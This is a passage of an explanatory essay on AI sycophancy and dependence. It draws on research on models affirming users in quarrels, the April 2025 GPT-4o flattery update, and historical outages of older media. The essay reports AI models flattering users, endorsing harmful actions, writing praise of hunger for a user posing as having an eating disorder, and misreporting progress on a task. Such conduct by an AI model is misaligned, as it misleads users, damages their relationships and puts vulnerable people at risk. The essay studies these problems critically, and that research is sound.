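The effect also depends on how often the untrained model agreed with the mistake. If it did so only 1 percent of the time, the same strong training would raise that to about 4 percent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly disappears when a model is confident of the answer regardless of what the user thinks. This may be why models are so prone to sycophancy when users describe quarrels. A model can be sure of the capital of France but not of who was unkind at dinner when it has heard only one person's account.

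Shapira and colleagues also tested reward models on real data and found that many favoured agreement, and that sycophancy changed in the predicted direction. They propose lowering the scores of agreeing answers enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. This would not remove any sycophancy the model started with. It also works best where someone can establish that the user's belief is false, which is rarely possible in a quarrel.

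### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among the update's unintended effects. In one case that Bloomberg reported and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells, ChatGPT wrote affirmations in praise of hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

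By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

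The checks before release also failed. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before release. Users in a small trial liked the new version, but the trial relied on their ratings, preferences and amount of use, so it could hardly detect a fault that they enjoyed.

People may also like a conversation that harms them. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found rare cases in which the chatbot had undermined someone's ability to make their own decisions. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, those users at first rated the conversations positively.

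### How often models take the user's side

The best-known measurements of sycophancy come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They study what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions and self-image, not only their factual claims. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the reply flatters the user even though it contradicts them.

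Researchers gave 11 models three kinds of text. The first was 3,027 requests for advice that people on Reddit or professional columnists had already answered. The people endorsed the user's action in 39 percent of cases and the models in about 87 percent, a gap of about 48 percentage points. The widely quoted summary, that AI affirms users 49 percent more often than humans do, seems to be an average of such percentage-point gaps. If so, it understates the difference, because on these requests the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

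These percentages leave out answers that took no clear side. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers openly approved or disapproved. When the researchers counted the vaguer answers in various ways, models still endorsed users much more than people did.

The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models cleared the writer in 51 percent of them. According to an earlier version of the article by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models had to give a bare verdict for or against the writer. Random guessing would have cleared about 50 percent, so poor judgement could produce this figure as easily as flattery could.

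The third set described harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47 percent of them, again counting only answers that took a side.

Sycophantic answers can sound impartial. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions were "unconventional" and seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

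### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them wrong, and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and moral or as unreasonable and immoral.

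Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had been in the right. They also rated how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after sycophantic answers than after critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, answer in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
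| Imagined dispute, answer said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, in which people already knew the other person and had opinions of their own. Their willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10 percent, compared with 28 and 21 percent in the imagined disputes. People who wrote to the other person admitted fault or apologised in 75 percent of cases after the AI criticised them, and in 50 percent after it agreed with them.

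The style of the answers made no difference to these judgements. Warm criticism affected people about as much as cold criticism, which supports the distinction between politeness and sycophancy.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. They also thought the sycophantic and critical chatbots were equally objective, according to Stanford. A developer who relied on such ratings would reward the version that made people less willing to apologise.

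The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral chatbot. They compared people who had just heard praise with people who had just heard condemnation, so either could have caused the difference. The researchers had tried neutral answers but found that people often took them as approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic assistants with neutral ones. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider the other person's point of view less, than those who talked to the neutral one. The participants answered different questions from Cheng's, so the two results don't contradict each other. But together they suggest that some of the difference Cheng found came from the non-sycophantic assistant's criticism, and that replacing flattery with neutrality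 would help less than the table implies.

In the same researchers' three-week trial, the sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with real social contact than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70, and the two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. The sycophantic group also became nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic assistant expected it to take more effort for a friend or relative to understand them, and felt less need to discuss the matter further. Flattery may therefore add to the decline in small requests between people that Zhao and colleagues found among ordinary users.

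Warning people about sycophancy does little to protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people used a sycophantic chatbot to discuss a real conflict. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but they were still about as sure of being right, and about as unwilling to make amends, as people who saw no banner. The laws on companion chatbots in New York and California require notices much like the first banner, so those notices are unlikely to reduce the effects of flattery.

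### The scores of 2026

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. The most useful figures for spring 2026 come from real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a million conversations with Claude in March and April and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another Claude model judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, checking, for example, whether it was willing to disagree and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

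The rate of sycophancy was 18 percent when users argued back, compared with 9 percent when they didn't. People argued back most often about relationships. Some criticised Claude's first assessment, and others gave a lot of detail from their own side, which made it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship dilemmas for training. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. On relationship questions, the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. To make the test hard, Anthropic had the models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had already given in. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy, and an older model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy,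 but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic makes the model it tested, and it used one of its own models for the grading. It also changed many other things between versions, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. The 25 percent figure isn't comparable with Cheng's because it counts flattery in all relationship conversations, including those where the user had done nothing wrong.

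Scores also depend on how people ask. Research cited in *SyPS* (2026), a test of how sensitive models are to wording, found that models agree more when users sound certain, write in the first person, or make statements instead of asking questions. So "I was right to leave, wasn't I?" is likely to get a friendlier verdict than a question about what each side might say, and someone in the middle of a quarrel is more likely to write the first.

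### Broadcasters, feeds and advice columns

Earlier media companies also had reasons to please their users. American broadcasters earned money from advertisers who wanted large audiences, so they avoided programmes that would make people switch off. Telephone companies encouraged chat once they saw that it was profitable. Social media companies predict which posts will hold each user's attention and show those, which is closer to how an assistant learns to agree.

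None of these media provided judgments on an individual's quarrel. On the radio, the *Lonesome Gal* could tell every man listening that he deserved kindness, but she knew nothing about his wife. A feed can show an angry husband a hundred posts about ungrateful wives, but he still has to decide whether they describe his own wife.

The nearest precedent is the newspaper advice column. Like an assistant, a columnist heard only one side of a quarrel. But she answered in print, for thousands of readers who had no stake in the quarrel and might enjoy seeing the letter-writer corrected. An assistant answers in private, and the only person who rates the answer is usually the person it concerns. The history of broadcasting gives good reason to expect commercial pressure towards flattery, but it can't be used to measure how strongly personal flattery affects people.

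### Two partners, two assistants

Ruth works nights. Her husband, Daniel, invites his mother to stay for ten days without asking Ruth, and on the third day Ruth goes to her sister's to sleep. She and Daniel then each open a chatbot.

A married couple, Ruth and Daniel, each ask an AI assistant about the same argument. Ruth writes that her husband filled the house with guests while she was trying to sleep, but doesn't mention that his mother was recovering from an operation. Daniel writes that his wife walked out during his mother's recovery, leaving out that she works night shifts. Both accounts are true but incomplete. A sycophantic assistant tells Ruth that she set a healthy boundary and tells Daniel that he needn't apologise for caring for a parent, and to each of them the advice seems impartial.

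The letters in Cheng's experiments allow a rough estimate of how sycophancy could affect a couple's quarrels. If Ruth and Daniel decide independently and each apologises as often as those participants did, the chance that neither apologises is about 6 percent after critical answers (25 percent of 25 percent) and 25 percent after sycophantic ones (50 percent of 50 percent). This exaggerates the effect, because the participants were writing about imagined disputes and the comparison is with outright criticism. But a modest effect on one person can still become a large one on a couple, since one apology is often enough to end a quarrel.

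Both partners may well be using the same model, which has then contradicted itself without either of them knowing. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) includes a test for this, in which pairs of prompts describe the same conflict from opposite sides to see whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story. This is a fairer test than the Reddit posts because it does not depend on a forum's opinion of who was wrong.

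Ruth and Daniel could run the same test by reading each other's answers, but private accounts make that unlikely. Memory may make sycophancy worse, since after a year Ruth's assistant would have stored many of her complaints about Daniel and none of his about her. OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this was true in general.

An assistant could also help them by telling Ruth that it has heard only her side and asking what Daniel would say about the invitation. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than critical ones did, so even this question might help. Nobody has yet followed both members of a couple through a dispute to see whether their assistants prolonged or shortened it.

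### Do friends do any better?

Ruth's sister would probably have taken her side too. Cheng and colleagues tested part of this objection by telling some participants that the answer came from a person. The same words influenced participants just as much whether they thought a person or an AI had written them, although they trusted the person more.

The measurements don't show how often friends flatter each other, because Cheng's human answers came from strangers on Reddit and professional columnists, who can be frank more easily. Friends may endorse one another far more than 39 percent of the time. But the sister knows Daniel, may have heard his version and will have to sit next to him at Christmas. She may also tire of the subject after a few days, while the assistant will discuss it at any hour for as long as Ruth likes.

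Some people benefit from that patience. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 users of AI companions, who often valued talking without being judged. One autistic interviewee felt safer sharing things with an AI because people judged them for oversharing. This is a good argument for empathy and patience, but an assistant can offer both without telling the user that everyone else is at fault.

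Developers can reduce sycophancy a good deal if they choose to. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of data on people's preferences can remove a bias built into the comparisons. Anthropic's method partly avoids this problem because its grader follows written principles instead of users' approval, and the results are encouraging. Small changes help too. Stanford reports that a model becomes more critical if it has to begin its answer with "wait a minute". It is less certain that developers will make such changes, because customers like sycophancy.

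Users differ in whether they want an assistant that agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 percent, mainly because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The journalist Caddy (2026) found the same division in *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*. One user told her that the praise was sycophantic but "gives me dopamine hits".

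Companies may respond by letting people choose their assistant's personality, as OpenAI proposed after withdrawing the update. This would help people who want disagreement, but those who prefer praise would still get it, probably including many who most need to hear the other side of a quarrel. Blatant flattery of the kind OpenAI withdrew will probably become rare in general assistants, because it embarrasses companies and they can now test for it. Quiet agreement with one partner's account of the other will probably last much longer, because it is harder to detect and easier to enjoy.

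## Dependence: what happens when the technology is taken away

Dependence on a technology means that going without it is hard or harmful, however many hours a person spends with it. An accountant may spend eight hours a day in a spreadsheet and never think of it on holiday, while someone who uses the telephone twice a week may need it badly on the night a relative has a heart attack. An assistant that agrees with people gives them a reason to come back, but they can do so often without depending on it.

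Practical dependence develops when people arrange their lives around a technology, so that losing it disrupts their work, plans or safety. Emotional dependence develops when the technology meets a need for closeness, and losing it feels like losing company. Compulsive use means people keep using it against their own wishes, for example after trying and failing to cut down.

| Technology | Practical dependence | Emotional dependence | Compulsive use |
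|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Emergency calls, business, burglar alarms | Talk with friends and relatives | Little sign of it, though many people find a ringing telephone hard to ignore |
| Television | Cheap entertainment, keeping children quiet | Company for people who are alone | Viewers who want to watch less and can't |
| Smartphone | Directions, tickets, plans changed at short notice | Messages from partners and friends | Longer on social media than people intend |

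People often notice what they rely on only when they lose it, so the best evidence comes from studies of people going without. Outages caused by events such as strikes and fires cut off everyone, including those who need the technology most. Deactivation experiments, which pay people to stop using a technology, allow a fairer comparison but miss those who refuse the money.

### A newspaper strike and a telephone fire

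On 30 June 1945 the men who delivered eight New York newspapers went on strike, and most readers went without their usual paper for 17 days. After the first week, Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 60 people in Manhattan. Bernard Berelson published the results in 1949, and Schramm (1960) reprinted his article in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. Nearly everyone said that newspapers were important, mainly as a source of serious information. Only about a third could name a serious story they missed being able to follow, although the war in the Pacific was still going on.

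Half said some everyday task had become harder. They did not know what was on the radio or at the cinema, or they missed the shops' advertisements. A couple of women who followed the obituaries feared that an acquaintance might die without their knowing. Others missed the columnists. One reader, who had come from a small town and did not socialise much, said that people in the paper "became part of your family".

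At least half called reading the paper a habit. One person went from newsstand to newsstand looking for a copy, and another walked ten blocks. Some admitted reading the paper regularly although they thought they could spend the time better, which comes closest to compulsive use. A few were relieved to be without it, including a housewife who thought fewer stories about murder and divorce would be good for her nerves.

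As the week went on, people who missed the newspaper more outnumbered those who missed it less by about two to one. Most read something else instead, often old magazines, so they seem to have depended more on having something to read than on a particular newspaper. Berelson offered these findings as hypotheses because the group was small and better educated than average. Everyone could also still hear the news on the radio.

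On 27 February 1975, a fire in a New York exchange cut off 175,000 telephone customers in Manhattan, and the company took 23 days to restore service. Alan Wurtzel and Colin Turner surveyed 190 residents for *Latent Functions of the Telephone* (1977). Most felt isolated or uneasy, and they particularly missed calls to friends and relatives. But nearly half said life felt less hectic, and about four in ten enjoyed knowing that nobody could interrupt them by phone. Only about a third visited people more often, which suggests that visits did not replace most of the lost calls.

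A reader's post in TELECOM Digest, an online newsletter, summarises what New Yorkers told the *New York Times* during the outage. Merchants and residents worried more about being unable to call the police than about losing business, and many burglar alarms had stopped working because they needed a telephone line. The summary is second-hand, but the alarms show how practical dependence grows as people attach new services to a technology that works, and each new service makes a failure of that technology more serious.

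### A month without television

In the autumn of 1978, the Minneapolis television station WCCO-TV called 45 randomly chosen households and offered each $500 to go without television for a month. Twenty-seven refused. Many of the elderly people said they were alone and television was their only friend, and several people hinted that they would risk divorce. Bill Moyers Journal's *TV or Not TV?* (1979) follows five families who accepted.

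| Family | Hours the set was on each day | During the month | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraft | 10.5 | Tense at first, then more talk and a better school report | Set soon back on, but the father said he talked things out with the children more |
| Gessner | 9.1 | Mother and son became closer | Mother said she had broken television's hold on her |
| Laurent | About 6 | Little trouble, more time listening to the children | Not reported |
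| Mobley | About 5.5 | Father nervous and irritable, then more games and reading | Father still spent more time with his children |
| Belde | Not reported | Bored and tense, and the husband's smoking doubled | Back to their old habits |

The Krafts had the set on longest, although nobody was watching for some of those hours, and they hardly missed it after the first week. Pat Gessner's use was the most clearly compulsive. Before the experiment she had tried to cut down and to stop, and she felt guilty that she hesitated to turn off a programme when her son wanted attention. Clyde Mobley missed the company when working alone in the den. The Beldes' trouble was partly practical, because they spent a lot on films and restaurants when they couldn't watch at home. Patricia Belde read the listings every night for programmes she could not see.

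Five families on camera cannot show how common any of these reactions was, and the most dependent people were probably among the 27 who refused. A 1974 *Denver Post* experiment has the same problem. Mother Earth News' *End Your TV Addiction* reports that 15 of 25 families lasted a month and found their homes calmer, but the ten that gave up might have described the month differently. TIME's *Life Without the Tube* describes more alarming results from Munich, where a psychological society asked 184 habitual viewers to give up television for a year. The society blamed the lack of television for moodiness, violence at home and extramarital affairs. Some of any 184 people will quarrel or have an affair within a year, so these reports mean little without a comparison group.

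Households whose only set had broken are a better guide to the average family than those that chose to go without. Steiner collected accounts from households with broken sets for the survey that also asked parents about rules. *Television Addiction* (Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi, 2002) quotes one wife who said, "We did nothing--my husband and I talked." It also quotes Charles Winick's review of the studies in which families gave up television. The first three or four days were the worst for most people, and the usual routines broke down in over half of the households. By the second week, people had commonly begun to adapt. Nobody had gathered systematic figures on how common the symptoms were.

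### Using something for longer than one wants

Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi suggest how watching television can become compulsive. They signalled people by beeper six to eight times a day for a week and had them write down what they were doing and how they felt. Viewers felt relaxed within moments of turning on the set. When they turned it off, the relaxation ended but they still felt passive. They therefore learned to expect that stopping would feel worse, and kept watching even though they enjoyed it less the longer they watched. The article compares this to a tranquilliser that leaves the body quickly, which is more likely to cause dependence than one that leaves slowly because the user notices it wearing off.

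Smartphones have this pull too, and they matter much more in practical ways. When a storm left many New Yorkers without working phones in 2012, one told a reporter that people had to make plans and stick to them, "like we were back in 1998". Elezea's *The impact of a sudden lack of information* (2012) quotes another, Steve Juh, as saying that "you feel like a prisoner to your device". People in a blackout have good reasons to want a phone, even though Juh's remark sounds like compulsion.

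In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems accounted for about 31 percent of social media use. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 61 percent would accept less than 102 dollars, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of them to do so. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, and they spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news and were slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations.

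After the experiment, the abstainers used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group, and they asked for less money to give it up for another four weeks. A break would probably not have changed this if people had already been using Facebook exactly as much as they wanted, so some of their use seems to have been habit. It was not addiction in any strong sense, because most people stopped when paid and most went back afterwards. In a later experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and others asked more than 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to stop before the 2020 American election. Their emotional state improved by even less, 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

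Zhao and colleagues' participants did not feel worse on average without AI assistants either. The benefit of stopping depended on how long they had held an account, not on how many hours a day they used the assistants. For ordinary users, giving up Facebook or an AI assistant for a few weeks looks more like changing a habit than withdrawing from a drug.

### When the assistant stops working

Chatbots sometimes fail for a few hours, but users can wait or switch to a competitor. A longer interruption came in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. In their early analysis of more than 8,000 people, the Italians' output fell by about half during the first two working days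 and then recovered. Their later analysis of more than 36,000 people found less dramatic effects. Inexperienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

Some programmers evaded the ban, which helps explain the quick recovery. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people had forgotten how they worked before it. The 51 daily users whom Beacock and colleagues studied in 2025 had become more dependent. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. After several messages saying the presentation was nearly finished, the chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting. Rhonda made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she also credited with helping her leave a religious cult.

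Rhonda could still do the work, but several others worried about losing that ability. Travis, an American who used AI for data analysis, had to stop himself from asking a chatbot for a simple sum. Valerie, who works in budgeting in Singapore, took longer lunches with colleagues thanks to AI but did not want to become "too reliant". Neither these worries nor the chatbots' errors made people plan to use chatbots less.

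Practical dependence may be greatest among people with the fewest other sources of help. Participants whose lives were unpredictable, because they lacked money, secure housing or supportive relatives, used AI for more parts of their lives and felt that it had done more for them. Losing access to a chatbot would be more serious for Angela, the woman with several jobs who used a chatbot as her trainer, nutritionist and advisor, than for a lawyer who could ask colleagues.

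### Losing a particular companion

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model it had corrected for flattery in April, from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested online under the label #Keep4o, and within about a day the company promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That could still have meant hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025.

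*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest against the replacement of GPT-4o. Some people complained that the change disrupted work they had built around the model. Others felt that they had lost a companion. Much of the anger came from having no choice, which turned private complaints into a collective protest. The posts show that people can depend on one model both practically and emotionally, but not how common this is, because people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post.

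*Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024) describes how 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app, reacted when it closed in September 2023. Their reactions ranged from indifference to the kind of grief people feel when someone dies. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service. The participants were volunteers, and people who had lost something important were probably more likely to take part.

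The interviews by Eom and Renner suggest why some losses are harder than others. Many participants valued a companion because it was available when people were not. One used it at night when unsure whether an asthma attack or an anxiety attack was starting. Another described going over the same worry at two in the morning until it passed, without waking a friend. Any competent chatbot could probably fill that role, just as old magazines replaced the newspaper for many of Berelson's readers. A companion whose character and shared history matter is harder to replace. One participant valued the AI's attentiveness all the more because they had lost their father, the one person who had seemed to understand them.

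Emotional dependence does not always deepen. Among these 20 users, who had had AI companions for four months to five years, some came to use them more heavily, some kept their use steady and some stopped. All 20 came from Reddit forums about AI companions, so the group probably included few people who had tried a companion briefly and lost interest.

### Counting the people who depend on AI

Companies can look for signs of dependence in far more conversations than outside researchers can. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week, which would be about 1.2 million of 800 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, meaning attachment at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. In the 1.5 million conversations with Claude mentioned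 earlier, Anthropic found severe attachment in about one in 1,200 and severe reliance in about one in 2,500. The two companies' results are not comparable because OpenAI counted people and Anthropic counted conversations.

Rare conditions are difficult to count with automatic detectors. If 0.15 percent of users are attached in this way, a detector might find all of them but also wrongly flag one in every thousand other users. It would then flag about 0.25 percent of users, and two in five of those would be mistakes. Detectors could just as plausibly miss people who are dependent. Someone who can no longer write a difficult email without ChatGPT sends it ordinary messages, and someone who wishes they used it less may never say so. The companies' estimates therefore mostly cover emotional dependence that users express openly, and probably miss much of the practical and compulsive kinds.

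Researchers also use questionnaires, many of them adapted from the criteria for drug dependence. Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi list the criteria as spending a great deal of time on the substance, using it more often than intended, trying and failing to cut down, giving up important activities for it, and having withdrawal symptoms. These criteria fit a harmful drug better than they fit something useful or pleasant. Satchell and colleagues made this point by rewriting a social media addiction scale to ask about spending time with friends in person. On the rewritten scale, 69 percent of 807 respondents qualified as addicted to their friends.

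People can also badly misjudge their own use. Diaries kept by WCCO's volunteers showed that nearly all had underestimated their viewing, and several watched more than twice as much as they had thought. A single total score is misleading too, because a nurse who needs an assistant to finish her notes and a teenager who cannot stop talking to a character at midnight might get the same one. The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI did measure emotional dependence separately from problematic use, and both were higher among people who spent longer with the chatbot. To identify compulsive use, researchers would do better to ask whether people have tried to cut down, whether they succeeded, and how continuing has harmed them.

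### The provider can end the relationship

Earlier technologies could fail, but companies could rarely change what one person was attached to while everything else stayed the same. When a network cancelled a favourite programme, all its viewers lost it at once. The maker of an AI companion can change how it talks to each user, as Replika's maker did in 2023, or close the service and keep the record of users' conversations. The company also has a financial interest in attachment, since users prefer assistants that flatter them and may pay to keep a companion they love.

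Users can limit this power. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women about companions they had built, and six of them had no programming experience when they started. Some kept memory files outside the official app, and others had connected several models to one system. A user could give such files to a different model if a company withdrew the old one. The companion would remember the same events but might sound different, and the protest over GPT-4o shows how much that can matter to users.

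Feng and colleagues found open-source systems that generate an account of what a companion did while the user was away, which the companion can bring up later. A user who believes that a companion spent the afternoon waiting may find it harder to stay away or to delete it.

Personal agents are more likely to deepen practical dependence than chatbots that only answer questions. If an agent that pays bills, books appointments and replies to the landlord stops working, its user loses that help and may not know which bills it has paid. The more accounts people connect, the more an outage resembles the one in 1975, when a fire in a telephone exchange also disabled burglar alarms. Users could prepare by keeping a list of what the agent does and occasionally doing those tasks themselves, but few are likely to practise. Competing agents would help only if users could transfer their permissions and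 records quickly.

### People said television was addictive too

Warnings of addiction have followed one technology after another. According to EBSCO's *Television addiction*, the most relevant work on television addiction appeared between 1986 and 1991, and researchers in this century have largely turned to the internet, video games and social media. This looks more like one worry passing to each new technology than a series of separate discoveries. The psychologist Robert McIlwraith, whom Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi quote, argued in 1998 that television could displace other activities without impairing people enough to count as a clinical addiction. Heavy viewing might also come from depression or social phobia, and then a diagnosis of television addiction would add nothing.

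This is a good argument against the word "addiction", but a weaker one against concern about dependence. In Gallup polls in the 1990s, two in five American adults and seven in ten teenagers said they watched too much television, and in other surveys about one adult in ten claimed to be addicted. They may not have been addicted, but many had difficulty watching less. Viewers had not solved this problem when researchers stopped writing about television.

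Society dealt with practical dependence on the telephone mainly by making the service reliable, rather than by persuading people to need it less. The same approach will probably be needed for personal agents, including advance notice of changes and a way for users to move their records elsewhere. These measures would also help people attached to an AI companion, though some would grieve however much notice they had. Reliability doesn't help compulsive users, who need an easy way to stop.

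If assistants follow television, most people who lose one will be irritable or disorganised for several days and will have largely adapted by the second week. Agents that handle money and correspondence will probably take longer to replace. A small share of companion users will suffer much more, and even OpenAI's 0.15 percent is more than a million people. An experiment could test this forecast by paying people to disconnect an agent they have used for a year and recording each week which tasks they resume, hand to someone else or leave undone.

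## Does the argument from earlier technologies hold?

Families who gave up television had mostly adapted by the second week, so people who lose an AI assistant probably will too. This is an argument by analogy, and every forecast about AI that starts from the telephone, radio or television has the same form:

1. AI assistants are household technologies of the same kind as the telephone, radio, television, the home internet and the smartphone.
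2. Those technologies had regular effects on home and social life.
3. The causes of those effects are present again.
4. AI assistants will therefore have similar effects.

Even if the premises are true, this conclusion is only probable. The third premise matters most, because two technologies that differ in other ways can have the same effect if they share the feature that causes it. If Javanese villagers skipped meetings because television filled their evenings, an assistant that fills evenings should have a similar effect, even though it holds conversations instead of showing programmes. Similarities unrelated to the cause, such as a screen or a monthly charge, add no support.

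### Four differences between AI and its predecessors

AI assistants answer their users and adapt to them. Listeners' bond with a radio host was one-sided partly because the host could not reply, so forecasts about AI companionship based on that bond are weaker. The forecast that people will use AI alone is stronger, because an assistant that remembers one person works badly on a shared account.

Personal agents also act for their users, and the closest precedent for that is a servant. In 1878 William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, thought Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of "messengers, errand boys and things of that kind" (quoted in an extract from Janna Quitney Anderson's 2005 book, published by Elon University). Preece saw the telephone as a substitute for people, and to some extent it was. Calls also came to replace unexpected visits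 from relatives, neighbours and door-to-door salesmen. As far as researchers could tell, the telephone did not reduce social contact overall, but it did remove some small dealings between people. An agent could remove more of them, because somebody still had to make a telephone call.

Assistants change after people adopt them, but so did some earlier technologies. Large changes in the internet between 1995 and 1998 may explain why the early harm found in the HomeNet study faded, and television's effect on Canadian voters depended on what the local station showed. Researchers could still explain those results by looking at what people did with the technology. Frequent updates mainly make each experiment go out of date sooner, so an experiment in which people give up ChatGPT for two weeks in 2026 is weak evidence about the assistants of 2030.

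AI has also spread faster than the telephone. About fifty years after Bell's invention, the United States had 17 million telephones, or one for every seven people, according to a 1920s text reprinted in NCpedia's *Primary Source*. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, 24 percent of American adults used chatbots every day and 4 percent used them "almost constantly", according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). But radio spread quickly too. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) reports 6,000 American radio sets in 1922, 1.5 million in 1923 and 17 million in 1932.

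Speed matters most for forecasts about manners and laws. Orben quotes David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become apparent, people have arranged so much around it that controlling it is difficult, expensive and slow. Hostesses had about twenty years to decide that they could invite people to dinner by telephone. If people come to rely on personal agents within five years, norms for them may form only after the agents have become hard to change.

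### Telephone, television or neither?

Earlier technologies did not all affect social life in the same way. In an article quoted in LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012), Fischer says that Americans, especially women, turned the telephone and the car into "technologies of sociability", but calls books and television "asocial stories". He suggests that people usually use new technologies for what they have always wanted to do, and that they like to stay in touch. But people have also always wanted to be entertained, so this rule fits both results and can't be used to predict which one a new technology will have.

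It is easier to defend a narrower claim, that technologies connecting people to each other tend to maintain contact, while those that occupy people's evenings tend to reduce it. Orben favours this kind of comparison, based on "affordances", the activities a technology lets people perform. She argues that it could let researchers apply lessons from one technology to the next, whereas a theory of "the smartphone" becomes useless when the next device arrives.

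An AI assistant can connect people, fill time, or take the place of someone the user would otherwise have asked. These three possibilities lead to different predictions.

| | Like a telephone | Like a television | In place of an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user does | Reaches other people | Spends the evening with it | Asks it instead of a friend or colleague |
| Effect of more hours a day | More contact | Less contact | Little, once the habit of asking people has gone |
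| Effect when friends adopt it too | More people to reach | Fewer people go out | Friends also ask less |
| Who loses most | People without access | The heaviest users | People whose contacts were mainly practical |
| AI use that fits | Group chats, rehearsing a hard conversation | Long sessions with a companion | Everyday questions and advice |

The last column fits ordinary assistants best. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the benefit of stopping depended on how long people had held an account, not on how many hours a day they used it. The column also fits the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, in which 53 percent of Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 20 percent say it is sometimes more reliable than friends or family.

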